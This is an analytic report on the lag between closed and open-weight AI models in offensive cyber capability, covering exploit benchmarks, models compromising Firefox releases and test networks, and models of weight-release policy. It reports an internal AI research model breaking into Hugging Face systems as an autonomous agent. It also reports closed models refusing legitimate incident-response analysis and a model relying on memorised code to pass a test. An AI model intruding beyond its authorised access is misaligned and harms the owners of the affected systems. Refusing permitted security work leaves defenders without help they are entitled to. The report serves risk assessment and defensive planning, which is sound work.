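GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 successes for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). If both models had the same number of attempts, chance could easily produce that difference. On this test, then, open-weight models had roughly matched Mythos Preview in less than five months, despite the size of the jump. A 12% success rate would be too low for routine work such as accounting, but it is probably enough for an attacker with many possible targets.

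Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its policy of restricting access looks better if GLM-5.3 is dangerous, but others reached similar conclusions. CAISI's assessment of 17 September, which Fasano and colleagues quote, found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks modelled on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has seen from an open-weight model. Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, which suggests that GLM-5.3 is about eight months behind GPT-5.2.

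In a separate test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that Irregular's researchers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model noticed what had changed because it remembered the original code. Scores on tests like this may therefore overstate how well a model finds flaws in code it has never seen.

### Six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each

Developers of open-source programs often publish a security fix some time before users receive it. Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on current versions of the Firefox browser, giving it only information that was public when each version came out (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The model compromised all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October and could read files on a visitor's computer. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing.

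Memorization can't fully explain this result, because Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights before Mozilla released any of the six versions. The $1,000 doesn't include preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, mostly on building a realistic offline environment and on early trials. An attacker would have to do some of that work too, but only once.

Epoch spent about as much on Google's Chrome browser and didn't manage to compromise it. Ament and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from open-weight models, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 Flash, a lighter version of the model, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3…* (2026). The two tests may have used different versions of Chrome or given the model different starting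 information, so Epoch's result applies only to its own test.

No provider's safeguards interfered with Epoch's experiments. Epoch reported an unpublished flaw that the recent attacks relied on, and Mozilla fixed it in its 27 October release. The fix should make similar attacks harder.

The Firefox result also shows that defenders have months until open-weight models reach a given level of skill, but after that only hours or days between publishing a fix and the first attack that exploits it. GLM-5.3 needed less than two days, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates weekly. If a fix becomes public at a random moment and ships with the next weekly update, there is a five-in-seven chance that it is public for more than two days before it ships. Ament and colleagues therefore recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and delivering them faster.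 Phone operating systems and router software also have a delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, and Mantell and Stewart expect more such attacks as open-weight models improve.

It is less clear how much harm GLM-5.3 has done. Blanco reports that on 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of known attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and victims often don't know which model an attacker used. Attackers had already begun to use open tools. Axios reports that in August, researchers at the company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

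To profit from a crime, an attacker whose model can write exploits still has to choose a target, stay hidden and turn the access into money. The benchmarks mostly don't measure these steps.

### A better-defended network

When defenders fix flaws and watch their networks, attackers need a more capable model, so a model that was good enough for an attack last year may not be good enough now.

AISI's tests show how much this can matter. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, which is weakly defended. AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps. It has stronger controls, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that nobody deliberately planted a way in. The results, from December, separate the closed models sharply:

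| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's results don't include an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests, so it would probably have failed on Zero Energy too. Whether the available model is at the frontier or half a year behind matters a great deal to an attacker who wants to get into a network like this.

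Real networks could be harder or easier to attack than the simulated one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. But many organisations have weaker defences than Zero Energy. OpenAI's models also had their cyber safeguards off, so an ordinary customer couldn't expect the same results.

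The better defences also didn't hold for long. First Proof was already testing GPT-6 Astra on mathematics in October, so the step from the weakly defended network to the hardened one took about six months of frontier progress, or less. Hardening a network once therefore gives defenders time rather than permanent safety, and they have to keep raising the threshold at least as fast as open-weight models improve.

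### The same models in defenders' hands

Defenders can use capable models too. Participants in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400. A flaw stays open until developers write a fix, test it and get it to users, so these counts don't show how much safer anyone is.

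Attackers have some lasting advantages. They need only one weak point, while defenders have to protect every system, and producing candidate attacks often takes less effort than checking every fix. But defenders can see their own code and records, and can fix a flaw before anyone attacks. Ament and colleagues make no claim about which side open-weight models will help more overall.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident that shows why defenders might want model weights they can run themselves. An autonomous agent broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, the company that runs the leading repository of open models. OpenAI later identified one of its internal research models as the main cause. Hugging Face wanted AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. It first tried closed models through commercial services, but they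 refused because the material contained real attack code. Hugging Face then did the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company.

This is a single case, and nobody has measured how often closed models refuse legitimate security work. Closed providers could also solve the problem without publishing weights, for instance by offering an emergency mode to responders whose identity they have checked.

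### Whom does withholding a model delay?

Commey's paper models this question mathematically. Suppose a developer has a model that helps both attackers and defenders, and decides not to publish the weights. People without access will look for an adequate substitute, meaning any model that can do the specific job. They might develop one themselves, steal one, buy access through an intermediary or download a rival's weights. A model that is adequate for finding flaws may not be adequate for breaking into a network on its own.

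Commey gives sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders separate acquisition rates, λ_S and λ_D. With a rate of λ per year, the average wait for a substitute is 1/λ years, and the chance of having found one by time t is

1 − e^(−λt).

In Commey's baseline, attackers get a substitute at a rate of 0.95 per year (λ_S) and defenders at 0.70 per year (λ_D), so the average wait is about 1.05 years for attackers and 1.43 years for defenders. After one year without a release, 61% of these attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50% of the defenders.

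To compare access over a longer period, Commey adds up the expected time each group has a substitute, giving less weight to later years. With a discount rate ρ, the result is

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

For ρ = 0.35, this comes to 2.09 discounted years for attackers and 1.90 for defenders. Because A always increases with λ, attackers get more access than defenders under restriction exactly when they find substitutes faster (λ_S > λ_D).

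An immediate release gives everyone access at once. After one year, the share of defenders with access is 50 percentage points higher than it would have been without the release, and the share of sophisticated attackers with access is 39 points higher. If defenders find substitutes faster than sophisticated attackers do (λ_D = 1.5, λ_S = 0.2), the release adds more access for attackers (82 points) than for defenders (22 points).

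It isn't clear which case is more realistic. A state agency may be able to steal a closed model, while a volunteer who maintains open-source software can't. But many defenders are large companies that can pay a closed provider or apply for a programme like Glasswing. Commey's rates are illustrative assumptions, and the lag in months doesn't provide actual rates because it measures when models come out, not when a particular group can use them.

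The model also assumes that attackers and defenders find their substitutes independently, but a release like GLM-5.3 gives both groups a substitute on the same day. The more often substitutes come from such releases, the smaller the difference between the two rates.

### The chance that a head start is long enough

A developer can also give selected defenders early access and release the weights later. This defender-first window succeeds only if the defenders have their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of μ per year and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is

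μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

Suppose λ_S is 0.95 a year, the window lasts five months, and μ is 2 a year, which means deployment takes six months on average. The first factor is then 2/2.95, or about 0.68, and the second is 1 − e^(−2.95 × 5/12), or about 0.71. Multiplying them gives a chance of about 48%. Commey's baseline assumes slightly faster deployment, at 2.5 a year, which would raise the chance to 55%.

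The defenders in Glasswing also had roughly five months between April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. A rival's release ends that period just as the developer's own release would. The table uses the same attacker rate throughout.

| Average time to deploy protection | 4-month window | 5-month window | 7-month window | 10-month window |
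|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 65% | 71% | 76% | 80% |
| 6 months | 42% | 48% | 56% | 62% |
| 5 years | 6% | 7% | 8% | 11% |

Deploying protection twice as fast helps more here than doubling the window. If deployment takes six months, lengthening the window from five months to ten raises the chance that defenders finish in time from 48% to 62%, while halving the deployment time instead raises it to 71%. A longer window helps less because it also gives attackers more time to find a substitute some other way. Even with no public release, the chance would reach only 68%.

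AISI's measured lag fell from between 6 and 10 months to between 4 and 7, which would reduce the chance by several percentage points. But λ_S already includes rivals' releases as one route to a substitute, so an analyst who uses the lag as the window should remove them from λ_S to avoid counting them twice. If attackers had no other route, a five-month window would succeed 57% of the time.

The exact percentages depend on strong assumptions. The formula treats an unfinished deployment as equally likely to finish in any week, but real projects have steps that take a minimum amount of time. If every organisation needed exactly six months, a five-month window would never be enough. The formula also describes one typical deployment, while in practice some organisations finish and others don't. It ignores faulty fixes and the possibility that a selected defender leaks the model. It applies only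 to defenders who get early access. A small hospital outside the programme, for example, gains nothing until a fix reaches it.

### When release costs more than it gives

Commey points out that an access advantage for attackers isn't enough to justify a release. Publishing the weights also gives the model to opportunistic attackers, who would never steal or train one. They almost never get the model while it is restricted, so a release gives them almost the full capability. A developer can't take the weights back if the damage turns out worse than expected. Attackers may also get more out of the same model than defenders do, for example if organisations are slow to install fixes.

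To weigh these effects, Commey compares four policies: permanent controlled access, a defender-first window, immediate release with default safeguards, and immediate release with hardly any restrictions. Skilled users can remove the safeguards, but the safeguards may still deter casual misuse. In the baseline, even though attackers find substitutes faster, the defender-first window ranks slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards, and controlled access ranks third.

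Commey then tested 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen of the inputs. Release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, the window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and release with hardly any restrictions in 6.8%. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of the combinations in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse, but in 38.2% in the quarter with the most.

These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. With wider ranges, controlled access was best in 32.3% of the combinations and release with safeguards in 33.4%. The useful part of the model is its list of what someone has to find out before a release, including how quickly defenders turn access into working protection and how many attackers would act only if the weights were public. For cybersecurity, most of the items on that list remain unmeasured.

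### What a release adds

Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argue that an open model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of its substitutes. If attackers can already do something equally well with a search engine, an older open-weight model or a closed service, publishing the new model adds little harm of that kind, even if its abilities look alarming on their own. As Commey summarises their argument, both the benefits and the harms of open models arise because users can adapt them and nobody can easily monitor their use.

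How much a new open-weight model adds to what attackers can do depends on which existing models count as substitutes for it. When GLM-5.3 came out, Mythos Preview could already write exploits about as well, but most attackers couldn't use it. They could download GLM-5.2, but it was less than half as good at developing exploits in the Japanese test, so GLM-5.3 added a lot to what they had. The next open-weight model may add much less. Ament and colleagues thought Kimi K3.1 Pro might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work, but an attacker who can already do the job with GLM-5.3 gains little from it.

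The test has a weakness because each release changes the baseline for the next one. Suppose ten models come out, and each raises the chance of a successful attack by three percentage points over the one before. Every developer can truthfully claim that its model made little difference, yet together they have raised the chance by 30 points. Also comparing each model with a fixed starting point would reveal the total increase, but it wouldn't show that any single developer could have prevented it by withholding its model.

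Marginal risk also depends on defences. If a release enables an attack that a software update can stop within a week, the added harm may be small, but the same increase in capability is far more serious when no countermeasure exists.

### Biology

Biological misuse differs from cyberattacks mainly in that defences take longer. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day. Most vaccines take years. Covid-19 vaccines were unusually fast, but still took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first major authorisations in the West, and manufacturers then needed many more months to produce enough doses.

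With a lag of four to seven months, defenders would usually not have a countermeasure ready by the time an open-weight model reached the dangerous level. If deployment takes five years on average, Commey's formula gives defenders a 7% chance of success with a five-month window. The true chance would be lower, because no vaccine gets through development and trials in a few weeks. Defenders also may not know which disease to prepare for. Some measures, such as better ventilation, disease monitoring and checks on orders of synthetic DNA, work against many diseases and can be put in place before a dangerous model appears. For biology, doing this makes more sense than relying on the lag.

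The threshold is probably also higher for biological attacks than for cyberattacks. Someone who wants to cause an outbreak needs information, materials and practical laboratory skill, while a cyberattacker's model can often carry out much of the attack itself. A good score on a biology test therefore doesn't show that a model could enable an untrained person to cause an outbreak.

OpenAI made an early attempt to measure this risk before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity, to find out what a malicious user could get from it. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. It raised biological capability slightly at most compared with other open-weight models of the time.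 This marginal-risk argument contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

The comparison was reasonable in August 2025 but is not much help now. OpenAI was already treating newer closed models as "High" in biology that summer, as a precaution. By July 2026, CAISI had rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 in overall capability, and GPT-5.2 came out four months after gpt-oss. Open-weight models have therefore very probably passed o3 in general ability. They may not have passed it in dangerous biology, because developers may have removed some of the relevant training data. AISI also warns against inferring other capabilities from its cyber results, so the lag of 4 to 7 months in those results may not apply to biology.

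Biologists increasingly use language models for tasks such as reading the literature, writing and coding. Mantell and Stewart report that biologists now acknowledge using them almost as often as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. This shows that the models are useful in ordinary biological work, but it is little evidence of how much they would help someone without laboratory training. Updating OpenAI's test would require fine-tuning today's strongest open-weight models and comparing them both with what people could download in August 2025 and with what they can download now.

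## Predicting when open-weight models will reach a given threshold

A hospital group that has to replace its oldest systems before attackers can download a capable model needs a date to work towards. The simplest forecast starts from what closed models can already do:

date an open-weight model crosses the threshold = date a closed model crossed it + lag for that kind of task.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can break into Zero Energy, AISI's hardened test network, and people outside OpenAI were using that model by October 2026. GLM-5.2 lagged closed models by almost seven months on AISI's simulated networks, so the first open-weight model to solve Zero Energy might appear around May 2027. AISI's overall range for the cybersecurity lag, 4 to 7 months, gives February to May, and the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025 would extend the forecast to August.

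### What goes into the forecast

The threshold has to be something a tester can check, such as solving Zero Energy in most runs for under $500. "As good as Mythos Preview" is too vague, because a model can match Mythos Preview at one kind of attack and fall short at another.

A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on its token budget. The technology site The Decoder describes a Lyptus Research study of 291 cybersecurity tasks, in which GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget increased from two million to ten million tokens. The leading horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget had the same effect as about ten months of progress. A forecaster who takes the crossing date from a test with a large budget and the lag from a test with a small one can be wrong by more than the lag itself.

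The forecast also depends on the hardware. For predicting when a capability will run on a single gaming card, the better figure is the 6-to-12-month lag Epoch AI found for models small enough to run on one.

The lag should come from similar tasks and measure how long open-weight models took to reach a given level, which is usually longer than a lag at launch like Raschka's. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 and scores 150 on the ECI. That October, Epoch AI put the average lag at 3.5 months, so the formula would have predicted an open-weight model at 150 points by late November. In the data from Epoch AI's May 2026 study, GLM-5.1 just missed that score on 7 April 2026, with 149.94, and Kimi K2.6 passed it on 20 April, more than eight months after GPT-5 came out.

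Some of that error comes from mixing two rules for deciding when an open model has caught up. Epoch ignored differences that weren't statistically significant when it calculated its 3.5-month figure. Under a rule like that, Kimi K2.5 might count as level with GPT-5, because it scored 148.2 in January with an uncertainty range that extended well above 150. The wait would then be under six months.

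Epoch's interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which excludes even a six-month wait, describes the uncertainty of an average. Single waits vary much more than an average does, so a forecast of one needs a wider range.

### Forecasts for Claude Mythos Preview

After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, several people predicted when open-weight models would catch up. At the start of June, Andrew Strait of AISI said that open-source models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). He expected them to match Mythos Preview in cybersecurity within months. Ethan Mollick, a management professor who writes about AI, assumed a lag of 8 to 12 months and expected open-weight equivalents between mid-October 2026 and mid-February 2027. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued that the lag was about four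 months.

| Assumed lag | Who assumed or measured it | Date, counting from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| about 4 months | Naam | August 2026 |
| 4–7 months | AISI, in July | August–November 2026 |
| 5–7 months | Strait | September–November 2026 |
| 5.7 months | Lyptus Research | around October 2026 |
| 8–12 months | Mollick | December 2026–April 2027 |

Mollick's own window, mid-October to mid-February, is two months earlier than the one in the table. His figures are consistent only if he counted from about mid-February, when Cloutier and colleagues assume Anthropic had finished the model. The lag he assumed was also more reasonable than it may look now, since the level-by-level analysis of private benchmarks had found a lag of 8 to 10 months.

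Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the two models count as equivalent, Naam's prediction was accurate to within a few weeks, and the earliest date in Mollick's predicted range was six weeks too late.

In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview were about equal at writing exploits. GLM-5.3 also scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known flaws. Axios reports that this was higher than the scores of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released after Mythos Preview. But GLM-5.3 trailed both of them on ExploitBench, and in Irregular's simulated attacks it performed like closed models from around December 2025.

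Epoch AI's composite, published on 16 October, shows GLM-5.3 to be 6 to 7 months behind closed models, but Epoch didn't give the starting day in its summary. If the lag is counted back from 16 October, it reaches mid-March to mid-April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 may have caught up with that model. If it is counted back from the release of the weights, it reaches February, when the strongest closed models were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, so GLM-5.3 hadn't caught up with Mythos Preview.

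Naam's forecast was better for a company that maintains a web browser, because such a company has to worry about exploits. The question is still open for a company worried about a model taking over its whole network unaided, and the period covered by Mollick's forecast runs until February.

### A lag of zero on 3 December

A forecaster can extrapolate the trend in the lag instead of assuming a fixed lag. Dborin (2026) did this for the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in *Prediction*, a post for his company, Doubleword. The lag on that index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line fitted to it would reach zero around 3 December 2026, about six months after he wrote the post.

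Dborin didn't believe the forecast himself. He repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. The lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two on the coding index, but had grown moderately on most of the others.

When the predicted date arrived, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. The extrapolation was therefore about three months too optimistic, and the flat average about two months too pessimistic. These comparisons are inexact because Raschka used a different index, the Progress Index, but that difference is unlikely to explain the extrapolation's whole three-month error.

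The trend line was unlikely to hold because the lag in coding had already fallen from 15 months to two. It couldn't fall by another 13 unless open-weight models took the lead, so the main source of the improvement had nearly run out. Extended into 2027, the same line would put open-weight models ahead of every closed one. That could happen, and Epoch rated Llama 3.1 405B level with the leading closed model for a while in 2024. But an open-weight developer would have to find something the closed labs haven't, and a trend of catching up is poor evidence that one will.

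### What happens when progress speeds up

As in the earlier example of competing developers, if the frontier's pace doubles from 2 to 4 ECI points a month and the lag stays at four months, the score gap grows from 8 points to 16. Forecasts for thresholds that closed models have already crossed stay the same, because the lag is the same.

For a threshold that no model has reached yet, the forecast needs another term:

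months until an open-weight model crosses = points still missing at the frontier / points gained per month + lag.

If the threshold lies 12 points above today's best closed model, closed models will reach it in 6 months at the old pace and 3 months at the new one. Open-weight models lag by 4 months, so they will reach it in 10 months at the old pace and 7 at the new one. Defenders have three fewer months to prepare at the new pace, even though the lag hasn't changed.

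But the lag might not stay at four months. The table compares open-weight developers who match the faster pace with those who continue at 2 points a month.

| Months since the frontier sped up | Lag and gap if they keep up | Lag and gap if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months, 8 points | 4 months, 8 points |
| 4 | 4 months, 16 points | 4 months, 16 points |
| 8 | 4 months, 16 points | 6 months, 24 points |
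| 12 | 4 months, 16 points | 8 months, 32 points |

For the first four months after closed models accelerate, open-weight models are still reaching levels that closed models passed before the acceleration. A steady lag in that period is therefore no evidence that open-weight models will keep up later.

The Progress Index may be in that period now, since closed models began improving on it twice as fast in the autumn. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches the score that closed models reached on 1 September, just as their pace picked up. Its short lag shows that open-weight developers kept up with the summer pace, but they have yet to match the autumn's progress.

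Acceleration also varies by type of model and by task. The frontier gains 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length, according to Epoch AI. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures, the exception being an index made from WeirdML, where a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. The faster pace may therefore not apply to tasks that resemble WeirdML.

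### Does pretraining loss predict anything?

The most dramatic sign of acceleration is in data from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has never seen, in this case code from OpenAI's own codebase, before any further training on tasks. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026 on, or 7.1 times as fast.

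*gw's Shortform* (2026), by a forum user, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If that is right, much of the drop is a one-off catch-up, and extrapolating it would be a mistake. gw doesn't claim to know whether this explanation is right, but argues that METR should have treated it as the default.

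Even a lasting acceleration in loss would be hard to turn into a date for a threshold. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and keeps what works. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be right after pretraining, but loss leaves out reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the same data as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. The models' scores and abilities rose enormously in that time. A sevenfold change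 in loss therefore can't be translated directly into a sevenfold change in how soon models cross thresholds.

These data also don't include any open-weight models. OpenAI could test some of them on the same code if their developers have published the pretrained versions, before any later training. Mowshowitz warns that models which split text into tokens differently get different scores, so OpenAI would have to correct for that. This would give an estimate of the lag in pretraining alone, which nobody currently has.

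### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and in November 2026 their developers faced two obstacles at once. A new American rule restricts their use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, where they had rented much of their computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic have also made distillation harder. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which is cheaper than discovering how to produce such outputs. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that both are delaying Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5.

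Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Because the lag grows by a day every day until the next release, a rough rule gives the effect:

average lag ≈ lag at release + half the time between releases.

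Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about three months behind at release. With six months between releases, the lag would average six months and reach nine just before each new release. With twelve months between releases, it would average nine months and reach fifteen. The rule treats Moonshot as the only open-weight developer, and releases by others would shorten the lag. It also assumes that Moonshot would still be only three months behind at each launch, which seems optimistic for a company that has lost much of its computing power. For comparison, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives nine months as the upper end of how far Chinese models may fall behind.

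These are expectations, and Moonshot's is for the worst case. Chinese companies also have a reason to describe the restrictions as damaging if they hope to see them relaxed. Any effect on the lag will probably take months to appear, since models due in early 2027 may have already finished most of their training. American developers also publish weights, which partly limits the damage. Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind at release, so if American developers stayed that close, the lag on the Progress Index could settle near six months even without new Chinese models.

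A developer can also lengthen the lag by not publishing a model's weights. Alibaba offers some of its Qwen models for download but sells its larger Qwen3-Max only as a service. In mid-August, Axios reported that Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. If Z.ai had stopped there, a model with these abilities would have existed in August without being open-weight, and Mollick's forecast might have looked better than Naam's. A forecast about open-weight models therefore depends partly on which models a few companies decide to publish, and those decisions can change much faster than their research.

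When closed labs keep their best models private, outsiders can't distil them, which should slow followers down. But trackers count only released models, so the published lag can shrink even if the gap between the labs' research stays the same. Defenders who rely on the published figure would then not know that their preparation time had started, unless the lab announced what its model can do, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

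### A crossing without a public threshold

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at each company had found them separately, "in recent months", while testing unreleased models. The companies don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and the newer post-quantum standards don't have them because they rest on different mathematics. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the companies name no algorithm and won't publish their methods or the exact discovery dates.

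So closed models have crossed a threshold that only a small group of people can state. If "recent months" means September to November, the cybersecurity lag of 4 to 7 months would mean an open-weight model crosses it between January and June 2027. But finding a flaw in the mathematics may be more like proving theorems. In First Proof's research mathematics, a system built on Kimi K3 seemed to be ten months or more behind, which would mean July 2027 at the earliest. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. An open-weight model could cross the threshold before they finish if the cybersecurity lag applies, but not if the mathematics lag does.

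Both estimates may be too early, because the usual lags are counted from a closed model's release, and these models haven't been released. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that the discoveries weren't just luck and that other developers' models will also find such weaknesses once those models are strong enough. According to the statement, American labs are not the only ones.

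The forecast could also fail because the threshold drops, even if open-weight models catch up no faster than expected. Discovering a mathematical weakness may take an exceptional model, while using a published method might take only a competent programmer and enough computing power. If the method leaked, the threshold for an attack would drop at once, possibly to a level that today's open-weight models passed long ago. Withholding the method keeps the threshold where it is, but it also means banks and hospitals can't test which models are close to it. Anthropic and OpenAI can, since they know what their models found. They could privately give each new open-weight model the same problem and warn officials when one gets near a solution.
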